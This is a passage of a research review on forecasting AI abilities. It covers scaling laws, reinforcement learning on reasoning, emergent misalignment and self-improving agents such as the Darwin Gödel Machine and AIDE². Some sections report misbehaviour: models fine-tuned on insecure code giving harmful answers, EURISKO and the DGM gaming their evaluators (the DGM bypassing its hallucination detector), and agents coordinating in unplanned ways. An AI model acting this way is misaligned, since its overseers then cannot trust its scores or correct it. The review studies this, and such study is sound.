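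Whether a task looks predictable also depends on the experimental set-up. Two studies had ten tasks in common and found different trends on three of them. Scores on a common-sense test changed direction in one study but followed a clean scaling law in the other, which used a different number of answer options. On another task, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better experiments might therefore make some of the 28 tasks predictable.

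### Giving small models part of the answer

The most ambitious test so far, from November 2026, also makes the task easier for small models, but without retraining them. van Adrichem and colleagues show a model part of a correct solution and measure how its score changes with the amount of help, H. Even models that score near zero unaided improve smoothly as H increases. In its simplest form, their law is

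score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃)))

so extra help has the same kind of effect as extra compute. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling. After fitting it to small models at every level of help, the researchers set H to zero and put in the larger model's compute.

In another version of the method, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each token. The team applied this version to Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, which scored 2% or less on GSM8K unaided. The law predicted the largest model's score of 25.9% to within 3 points, although that model used a thousand times as much compute. This forecast extrapolated much further than those of Snell and colleagues, but it covered only one target model. Its accuracy also depended on averaging over several seeds at most model sizes. With only one seed per size, the mean error over different sets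 of small models rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

The team also tested finished chat and reasoning models from the Qwen and Gemma families on competition mathematics and expert-level questions. Across these models and Delphi, the forecasts from hints had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for a standard curve. The standard curve was sometimes a weak baseline. Fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models that scored near zero, it predicted almost 100% for the 32-billion-parameter version, which scored 12%. The forecast from hints was off by 3 points.

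The main results leave out families in which every model scored zero, so they do not show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. The method also needs correct, readable solutions, which will become harder to write as models take on harder problems.

### Models trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training, complicates forecasts from pre-training compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can substantially change a model's scores without changing its pre-training compute. The Qwen and Gemma results include post-trained models, but van Adrichem and colleagues did not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

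Most forecasts for reinforcement learning concern a later point in the same run. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the early part of a run, and the final result closely matched the forecast in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that such forecasts were reliable on mathematics up to twice the compute used for the fit, but varied more on coding and planning.

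*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) comes closer to forecasting a large model from small ones. The researchers trained models on mathematics, fitted a law to those with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and used it to estimate how efficiently a 72-billion-parameter model would learn. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the gains levelled off. With equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one at first because it could take more training steps.

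None of these studies isolates heavy reinforcement learning and uses smaller models to forecast an ability that first appears in a larger one. Evaluators would have needed such a forecast to anticipate GPT-6 Astra's rise on ARC-AGI-3.

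## Behaviours that appear after pre-training

When a model does something new after post-training, the training may have created the ability, or it may have brought out one that the base model already had but rarely used. The difference matters for forecasting because evaluators could in principle find the ability by testing the base model thoroughly, but only if it was already there.

### Abilities that need examples in the prompt

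Lu and colleagues (2024) asked a similar question about the abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Most of the evidence for these abilities came from few-shot prompts, and Lu and colleagues suspected that the solved examples in those prompts accounted for much of the models' performance. Berti and colleagues report that Lu's team tested models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks. The team separated the effects of solved examples, chain-of-thought prompting and instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions.

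Without solved examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two of the tasks. The exceptions were Hindu Knowledge, which mostly requires memory, and Nonsense Word Grammar, which tests a formal grasp of language. Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge explain many of the abilities that had looked emergent. Instruction tuning raised scores, but in their view it did not give the models a real ability to reason.

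Solved examples can teach a model how to do a task, but they can also just show it which task to do and how to lay out the answer. A model that fails without them in this experiment may lack the ability, or it may have misread the request.

The study also does not explain in-context learning itself. Berti and colleagues note that larger models are better at it, so a jump in this general skill could produce jumps on many tasks at once. Induction heads explain the simplest form of in-context learning, continuing a repeated pattern, but not how a model learns a new kind of problem from three examples.

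Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, makes the philosophical objection that the debate about in-context learning misses the complexity-science sense of "emergent", which refers to a property of the network as a whole. That may be right, but the objection applies equally to every ability a network has, so it cannot show which stage of training produced a particular one.

Berti and colleagues also doubt that the result still matters, because newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 do so well on hard mathematics and science. Those scores suggest that something changed after the older models, though Lu and colleagues could still be right about the models they tested. The main change in how developers trained the newer models was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

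### How a model learns from checked answers

In earlier reinforcement learning, developers trained a second model to predict which outputs people would prefer, and then rewarded the language model for outputs that it rated highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that mathematics and programming allow a more objective reward, because software can compare an answer with the known solution or run the code against tests. The method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used works as follows:

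1. The model writes several answers to the same question (16 in DeepSeek's case).
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

4. It then changes the parameters so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more probable, and the tokens in the other answers become less probable.

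If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in a right answer gets the same credit, including any that contributed nothing, because the program checks only the result.

If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they get equal rewards and the model learns nothing from them. The method can therefore only strengthen what the model already does occasionally, which is the main reason to doubt that it creates new abilities.

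### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the "aha moment"

DeepSeek's experiment with DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known evidence on the other side. Developers usually train a model on worked solutions before they begin reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this step, partly because it suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried. The company started from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer, and the rewards depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the response kept to this format.

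Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, report that the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. Its answers grew steadily longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, although it was not explicitly rewarded for any of this. While solving an equation with nested square roots, a partly trained version wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its steps. Guo and colleagues present this as a sign that a model can develop problem-solving strategies by itself, given the right incentives.

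The longer preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports how often the model used words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", from a list drawn up by three experts. Their use rose gradually to five to seven times its original level. The word "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

Part of the spike, which looks like a sudden discovery, may be the result of a setting the team changed. At step 8,200, they doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both the length of the answers and their accuracy jumped. Longer answers leave the model more room to reconsider its reasoning.

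Success also depended on the starting model. DeepSeek first tried the method on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their answers got longer but became repetitive. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve, much as chain-of-thought prompting helped only larger models. But size was not the only factor. Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after the same kind of training, compared with 7.9% for the version that had been through ordinary post-training.

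DeepSeek also used that smaller experiment to check whether the reasoning habits came from OpenAI's models. It had found that some web pages in its pre-training data contained many answers written by those models, so DeepSeek-V3-Base might have picked up the habits from them. Qwen2-Math-7B came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, so its habits could not have come from o1. They could still have come from the many worked solutions that people had put online, in which writers also stop, notice an error and start again.

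### Self-reflection before reinforcement learning

Several groups looked for the same behaviour in models that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 mathematics problems. Its answers already contained a fair amount of self-reflection, including words such as "Aha" and "wait". One answer about Pascal's triangle included the words "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Self-reflection was more frequent in R1-Zero's answers than in its base model's, but R1-Zero's answers with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate than those without.

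Liu and colleagues also found a flaw in the training method that can lengthen answers without improving them. The version of the algorithm they examined divides each answer's reward signal by the answer's length. A wrong answer of 100 tokens might then get a penalty of 0.01 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens gets only 0.001. Because longer wrong answers are penalised less per token, the model drifts towards them. When the team removed this division in an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers still grew longer while the score was rising, but they grew less once progress slowed. Wrong answers became much shorter, with no loss of accuracy. So some of the extra length in such experiments comes from the algorithm, and some probably comes from better reasoning.

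The size of the improvement can also be misleading, because it depends on how the base model was prompted. Liu and colleagues tested the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five sets of mathematics problems. It averaged 7.9% with the prompt format that DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero, and 33.1% when given only the question. Reinforcement learning brought it to roughly 40% from either starting point, given suitable training questions. A researcher who used DeepSeek's format would therefore have reported a gain of about 32 points, most of which only recovered accuracy lost to the format. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had included questions joined to their answers in the pre-training text, which would explain why the model did best with no format.

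This result applies mainly to the Qwen models, which many academic teams have used to imitate R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3-Base, by contrast, answered questions more reliably with the format than without it, so a mismatched prompt probably does not explain most of R1-Zero's improvement from 15.6% to 77.9%.

*Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes one attempt to reproduce R1-Zero in which the model learned to correct itself in complex ways but never made human-sounding remarks about having an insight. The paper concludes that self-reflection alone cannot define an "aha moment", since other researchers had seen self-reflection before training began.

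The 2026 paper *Inherited, Not Invented* compares versions of one base model from pre-training and from mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training, and traces the habit of writing "wait" to training before reinforcement learning. It also cites newer work that supports the opposite view, including a report that self-verification emerged during reinforcement learning in a model with about a trillion parameters. That report did not measure how often the base model already checked its own work, so it does not show whether the behaviour was new or had only become more frequent.

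Guo and colleagues partly agree with their critics. They conclude that pre-trained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power can bring it out. The evidence on self-reflection supports this interpretation but does not show whether the trained models can solve problems that their base models could not.

### What a base model can solve in many attempts

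Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem has an independent chance p of success, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 10% of its attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 80% of attempts but never solves the second. The average scores are:

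| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 40% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 32 | 72% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for a user who wants one answer, yet the base model can solve more of the problems.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They used six sets of mathematics problems to compare base models, including Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with versions trained further with reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva set, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on mathematics with images gave similar results, although most of these started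 from models that already had some post-training.

In a separate experiment, the model's score with one attempt per problem rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems as training went on, while its score with 256 attempts fell. Reinforcement learning makes successful approaches more common, so the model tries fewer of the rare approaches that some problems need. Adding randomness to the trained model's answers recovered only a little of the lost score.

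A model with hundreds of attempts might sometimes guess the right number, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain correct solutions in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

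Yue and colleagues tested whether the trained model's reasoning was new by measuring how probable its answers were under the base model. The trained model's answers were about as probable as those the base model tended to give. This suggests that reinforcement learning had selected from existing lines of reasoning, but the test covered only two competition problems.

Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did extend what a model could solve. DeepSeek had trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, and it solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. The contrast with reinforcement learning makes sense, because distillation gives the model complete solutions from outside, whereas reinforcement learning gives it only feedback on its own attempts.

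*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that a short opening cue, without any training, recovers much of the gain in reliability from reinforcement learning. For Qwen3 models, the cue can be as simple as starting the answer with "Alright". If one word can do that, the base model must already have had most of what it needed to solve those problems.

### Why reliability still matters

One correct answer in 200 attempts is of little use to someone who cannot tell which one it is. Taking the most common answer does not solve this, because when a model is usually wrong, its most common answer is usually wrong too. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9.3% on AIME 2024 with single answers and only 13.4% when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers. R1-Zero's 77.9% is therefore a large practical change, even if its base model could have produced every one of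 its solutions given enough attempts.

When a program can check the result, for example by running tests on code, one success in 200 attempts may be enough, as in the network attack described earlier. Evaluators worried about such tasks should look at pass@k with a large k, while those worried about ordinary use should look at single attempts.

### Whether longer training reaches new problems

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually add abilities that the base model lacks, and suggested that better exploration or longer interaction with an environment might help. Their models were also much smaller than DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and most had trained only on mathematics. Letting the model make 32 attempts at each training question instead of 8 improved the results slightly, but the base model still solved more problems when both were tested with enough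 attempts.

Researchers at Nvidia replied later in 2025 with a study called ProRL. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. They reported that it solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require new reasoning produce no reward. Its remedy is a curriculum that orders the training problems so that the model can build up to the hard ones. It also proposes a fair test, which gives the base model and the trained model the same large number of attempts. Training has extended the model's range if it solves problems that the base model could not. If the trained model only does better at one attempt, training has redistributed probability among solutions that the base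 model could already produce.

A curriculum that starts with easier problems could teach a model to solve problems it almost never solves at first. Suppose a hard problem requires two separate steps, and the base model gets each right once in 1,000 tries. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so ordinary training on that problem would almost never produce a reward. But if easier problems each require only one of the steps, training on them first could raise the success rate on both steps to 50%. The model would then solve the hard problem in a quarter of its attempts. Each stage of training would only strengthen something the model already did occasionally, but the model would end up with an ability that no realistic test of the base model would have detected.

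Whether further training creates an ability or brings it out is partly a matter of degree, because nobody can establish that a base model's success rate is exactly zero. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a test with 256 attempts will miss it about 97% of the time. A study reporting that a model solved new problems has therefore shown that training made success common where it had been very rare, or perhaps impossible. Both kinds of change are equally hard to forecast.

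The short academic experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce large gains mainly by making existing abilities more reliable. They are weaker evidence about the leading companies' models, which have had far more of this training on far more varied tasks. Outsiders cannot run the same comparison on a model such as GPT-6 Astra because they don't have access to its base model.

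### Harmful behaviour from narrow fine-tuning

Some behaviours that appear after pre-training are unintended. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an evaluation had coordinated in ways nobody had set up. The origin of such behaviour is hard to trace in a large commercial system. Emergent misalignment, another unwanted behaviour, is easier to study because researchers can produce it on purpose and change one condition at a time. A misaligned model behaves in ways that conflict with what its developers intended. "Emergent" here means that the behaviour spread beyond anything in the training examples, not that it depends on model size.

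Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on programming tasks in which the assistant's answers contained security vulnerabilities. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. On one set of questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers selected these questions, so the 20% figure does not measure how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

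As a control, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on secure code. These models did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code is not enough by itself to cause misalignment. In a second control, models learned from insecure code in conversations that presented it as educational, and they did not become misaligned either. Secretly adding a vulnerability to a user's program is a kind of betrayal, but supplying one to a teacher who asked for it is harmless. The models' behaviour seems to have depended on this context as well as on the code.

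*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. On this account, the model learned the harmful behaviour from its pre-training text, which contains plenty of hostile and reckless writing, and safety training had suppressed it. The educational condition counts against the simplest form of this idea. If any fine-tuning on insecure code eroded safety training, the educational condition should have eroded it too.

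Another possibility is that the examples of insecure code strengthen a broader pattern that the model learned in pre-training, such as the way a malicious or careless person writes. A single shift towards that pattern would affect answers on many subjects, and examples with an innocent purpose would not cause it. Fine-tuning would then have selected a pattern the model already had, rather than only removing a restraint.

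Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model could distinguish the two explanations. If erosion fully explains the misbehaviour, the fine-tuned model should misbehave about as often as the base model on the same questions, once both can follow the question format. If the insecure examples select a harmful pattern, it should misbehave more often than the base model.

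## How AI systems are used to improve AI systems

Reinforcement learning on checked answers, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, has the same basic structure as most experiments in self-improvement. It is a loop with five steps:

1. Propose a change, such as new training examples, different parameter values or a rewritten piece of software.
2. Run the changed system.
3. Evaluate the result.
4. Keep the change if the score is good enough, and otherwise discard it.
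5. Start again from the version that survived.

The test, program or judge in step 3 is the evaluator. People usually choose the evaluator, the goal and the budget.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an older idea, was a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite was beneficial. Such proofs are rarely practical, so researchers now try a change and measure the result. How far that result can be trusted depends on the evaluator.

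Wen (2026) points out in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that repeating an improvement loop does not make it recursive. The improved system may have become better at its task without becoming better at making the next improvement. A direct test would give the old and new versions the same system to improve and the same budget, then compare the results. Researchers have built loops to improve a model's weights, the algorithms and infrastructure that train it, and an agent's software, but few have run this test.

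### Training on filtered answers

STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, was an early self-improvement loop for language models, introduced in 2022. According to 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a history of the field on a Chinese technology site, the model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers. The researchers fine-tune the model on the solutions that reach the right answer, and the updated model writes the next batch. As in reinforcement learning, a model that got everything wrong would learn nothing, so STaR also gives the model the correct answer, has it work backwards to a solution, and adds that solution to the training data.

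The filter checks only the final answer, so bad reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck can pass. Working backwards from a given answer adds to this risk, because a model can write a plausible justification for one it could not have found.

Each round of STaR helps the next in one narrow sense, because a better model produces more correct solutions to train on. But people supply the problems, the answers and the training method. As the model solves more of the fixed set of problems, it has less left to learn from them, and nothing in the process makes it better at designing its own training.

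### What happens without a reliable filter

Training a model repeatedly on its own unfiltered output tends to make it lose rare cases. *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this loss as documented, but an irreversible collapse across the whole internet as speculation.

A model trained on another model's text can lose a rare expression by chance. Suppose that an expression appears in one passage out of 1,000, and that each new model trains on 1,000 passages written by the previous one. The chance that none of them contains the expression is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and in that case the next model cannot learn it. Even if every model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training text, the expression has an 84% chance of disappearing within ten rounds. Larger samples slow the loss, and mixing in some of the original human text prevents it by repeatedly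 reintroducing the expression.

Errors can also build up when a model trains on problems and answers it generates itself. R-Zero splits one model into a challenger, which writes problems, and a solver, which answers them. The challenger earns the highest reward for problems the solver gets right about half the time, so the difficulty rises with the solver's ability. According to *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, by the Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), this raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on mathematics tests by 6.49 points. But after a few rounds, the answers the system generated for its own problems became less reliable, and performance fell. Absolute Zero also writes its own problems, but it runs code to check that each problem is valid and each answer is right.

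A reliable check keeps errors out but doesn't preserve variety, as Yue and colleagues' results on reinforcement learning showed.

### Models that write their own training material

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes SEAL (Self-Adapting LLMs), a method in which a model generates instructions for its own fine-tuning on new material. These instructions, called a "self-edit", specify training examples and sometimes training settings, such as how much each step should change the parameters. An inner loop fine-tunes the model as the self-edit specifies. An outer loop tests the updated model and uses its score as a reward, which trains the model to write self-edits that lead to higher scores.

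According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷's summary of the paper, accuracy on questions about newly supplied facts rose from 32.7% to 47.0% after two rounds of reinforcement learning. On a set of reasoning puzzles, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's share of successful adaptations rose from 20% to 72.5%. Training material that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote for itself also worked better than material from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model.

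SEAL comes closer to recursion than STaR does, because its outer loop trains the model to produce better updates to itself. The result on puzzles is evidence that the model improved at this. But the improvement comes from a reinforcement-learning algorithm that people designed, and neither experiment tested whether a model that has absorbed one set of facts writes better self-edits for the next. Repeated updates may even make the model worse at writing them, since learning new material can overwrite earlier abilities (catastrophic forgetting). The method also takes a lot of computation, because scoring a single self-edit requires fine-tuning the model and testing it again.

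### Direct edits to the weights

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, removed training from the process. They gave a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and to its marked answers on practice mathematics problems. The model could write code to inspect or overwrite the weights, and could run itself up to 20 times to test its edits. The software blocked the usual training algorithms, so every new value came from code the model wrote. In earlier work by another group, a leading model edited the weights of a much smaller one.

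The model left many answers unfinished because it ran out of tokens, sometimes while repeating one sentence hundreds of times. In its most successful session, it added 0.5 to one kind of parameter in all 48 of its linear-attention layers. According to the model's explanation, this made the layers forget earlier text faster. Accuracy on 490 unseen problems rose from 57.2% to 63.8%.

The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, a slightly larger change than the rise in accuracy. The edit therefore seems mainly to have helped the model finish its answers rather than teaching it new mathematics. A higher token limit might have recovered some of the same answers, though it would have used more tokens per answer.

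Fan and colleagues also report that accuracy "only rises" over eight sessions. The gains did not compound, because every session began from the original weights. The model submitted no edit in five sessions, and its edits in the other three gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points. The 0.5-point gain could easily be chance. Each submitted edit replaced the one before, so accuracy rose each time only because the results happened to come in ascending order, which three unequal results in random order would do one time in six.

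The paper describes the ability as emerging with scale. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models made edits that broke them. But each of these smaller models had only one session on its own weights, which is weak evidence when results vary so much between sessions. The 27-billion-parameter model also failed to improve itself at the token limit used for all four sizes. It succeeded only with a lower limit, which let it run more tests.

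A second experiment tested whether the model could find a fault. In a copy of the model, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise, after which the copy solved none of 200 problems. The undamaged model examined the copy and found that one matrix contained a value 1,397 times the median. It capped extreme values in that matrix and 19 others, which raised accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. Accuracy reached 55.0% when the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, so the model had found the fault, but its other changes lowered accuracy.

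None of these experiments shows whether an edited model is better at editing. Fan and colleagues leave that to future work, in which the edited model would run the next session on itself.

### Faster algorithms and infrastructure

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for better programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works:

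1. A person writes the instructions and supplies a first version of the program and an evaluator that scores new versions.
2. AlphaEvolve draws earlier programs from a database and instructions from a pool of prompts.
3. Language models use these to write modified programs.
4. The evaluator runs and scores each new program.
5. The best correct programs go into the database, and the search continues from step 2.

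Two kinds of Gemini model write the programs. The faster Flash models produce many suggestions, and the Pro models work through fewer in more depth. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language models supplying the mutations. Besides the highest-scoring program, the database may keep separate populations, or programs that differ in length and complexity, so that the search does not settle too early on one approach.

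*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, hardware design and the code for matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's uses. The most relevant result for self-improvement is that, according to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, AlphaEvolve made an important kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened the whole training run by about 1%. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip.

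The two percentages imply that this kernel took up about a twentieth of the training time, so even a kernel that took no time at all would have saved only about 5%. AlphaEvolve would have to improve many other parts of training to speed it up much more.

Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, so using it to speed up Gemini training creates a real but weak feedback loop. If Google used the saved time for more training, a later Gemini model would get about 1% more compute. With the scaling exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues measured, that would lower its loss by about 0.05%. The kernel result measures training time, not whether the resulting model makes AlphaEvolve better at finding the next improvement.

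### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent's scaffold is ordinary software, so an agent that can program can change its own scaffold. This is cheaper than training a new model, and people can read the changes. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, for example, describes an agent that edits its own code. Each improvement in its coding is meant to help it make later edits.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes the best-known system of this kind, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). The DGM replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests and keeps an archive of agents. In each round, it picks an agent from the archive, and that agent reads its own code and a record of its failures, then writes a modified version of itself. If the new version works, the DGM tests it on programming tasks and adds it to the archive. Agents with mediocre scores can stay, because one of their descendants may become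 the best.

"Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents" reports that the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents developed better tools for editing files and handling long inputs, and a procedure for writing several solutions and comparing them. These changes are useful, though human engineers make similar ones to commercial coding agents. The model inside the agent and the rules for choosing agents from the archive stayed the same.

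### AIDE² and its held-out tests

In July 2026, the company Weco AI reported results from AIDE², which applies the same idea to agents that do machine-learning research. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a program on a task, using a public score for feedback. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. Each rewritten version then attempts tasks in machine learning, optimisation and the design of agent scaffolds, and gets a grade:

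grade = average private score over all tasks

The private scores come from data the research agent never sees. The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if its grade is higher than the best so far. Every version has the same budget for each task, so a higher grade cannot come from a larger budget.

In an eight-day run without human intervention, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, exceeding the 0.749 scored by a commercial agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. In two repeat runs, the loop accepted two and four rewrites.

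Since the loop had selected agents by grade, the rise could partly reflect luck or overfitting. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection:

| Agent | Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | Machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) | Research code (FML-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
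| Best agent after the run | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Human-engineered agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

Higher is better in every column, and the margins are one standard error. The final agent clearly improved on the starting one, most convincingly on the contests. How it compares with the human-engineered agent is less clear. The two are effectively tied on research code, and the gap between them on machine-learning competitions is about the size of its uncertainty. The human-engineered agent did no better than the starting agent on the contests, so it was not a demanding baseline there. The weather result comes from a single task with three runs per agent.

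The eight days also depended on the two years of human work, because the human-engineered agent ran the outer loop and proposed every rewrite. That agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, while the research agents used the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash.

Much of the improvement probably came from better use of the budget. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring program and included the full history of its attempts in each prompt. The final agent switches between five strategies and replaces the full history with a short summary, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter. Shorter prompts can allow more attempts within a fixed budget.

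The new scaffold also helped other models, but not on every task. On the contests, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the final scaffold, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1796 with the starting scaffold. On the machine-learning competitions, the new scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

### Whether the improved agent is a better improver

A higher benchmark score does not guarantee that an agent will be better at improving agents. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between coding agents' benchmark scores and their potential for further self-improvement. For instance, an agent might score well because of a trick that suits the benchmark but gives its descendants little to build on. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore rates an agent by how well its descendants perform.

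In the DGM experiments, the best score on SWE-bench was 50.0% when the improved agents modified themselves, but 39.0% when the agent that wrote the modifications stayed fixed. This is the clearest evidence among these systems that improved agents are better at making further improvements. Still, 19 of the 30 points of improvement did not need a better improver. The other 11 are harder to interpret because such searches vary a lot between runs. Weco's three runs, for example, had seven, two and four accepted rewrites. The result also concerns programming, where the task requires nearly the same skill as self-modification.

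The agent doing the rewriting never changed in AIDE²'s main run, so that run could not show whether an improved agent is also better at improving agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment they call the ignition test. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps and tried to improve it further in six runs of 50 steps each. In three runs that agent rewrote itself, and in the other three the human-engineered agent did the rewriting.

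The average final grades were 0.780 with the self-improved agent as the improver and 0.782 with the human-engineered one. The self-improved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-engineered one, so it may have been more efficient. Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs. Both averages are also close to the original run's 0.778, so these tasks may have left too little room for a better improver to produce higher grades.

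Wen similarly concludes that, across the wider field, some systems have improved how they produce later updates in limited settings, but none has shown reliable acceleration. For research agents, *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) finds that no study has yet established a mechanism that turns progress on research tasks into sustained gains in research ability.

### Exploiting the evaluator

These loops fail mainly by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator instead of finding a real improvement, which researchers call reward hacking. The loop keeps whatever scores well, so the more candidates it tries, the more likely it is to keep one that exploits a flaw.

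Self-improving systems can exploit the way they are scored, a problem older than language models. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in 1981, wrote and rated its own problem-solving rules. According to 虎嗅网, one rule earned a rating near the maximum by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something useful. More recently, when the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) was set the goal of reducing hallucinations (false output), it sometimes bypassed the mechanism that detected them, which can improve the score without fixing the fault.

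Hidden tests help a self-improvement loop reject rewrites that do well only on the public score. In AIDE², about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the outer loop rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score. A loop that selected on the public score might have accepted them, and every later version would have inherited their weaknesses.

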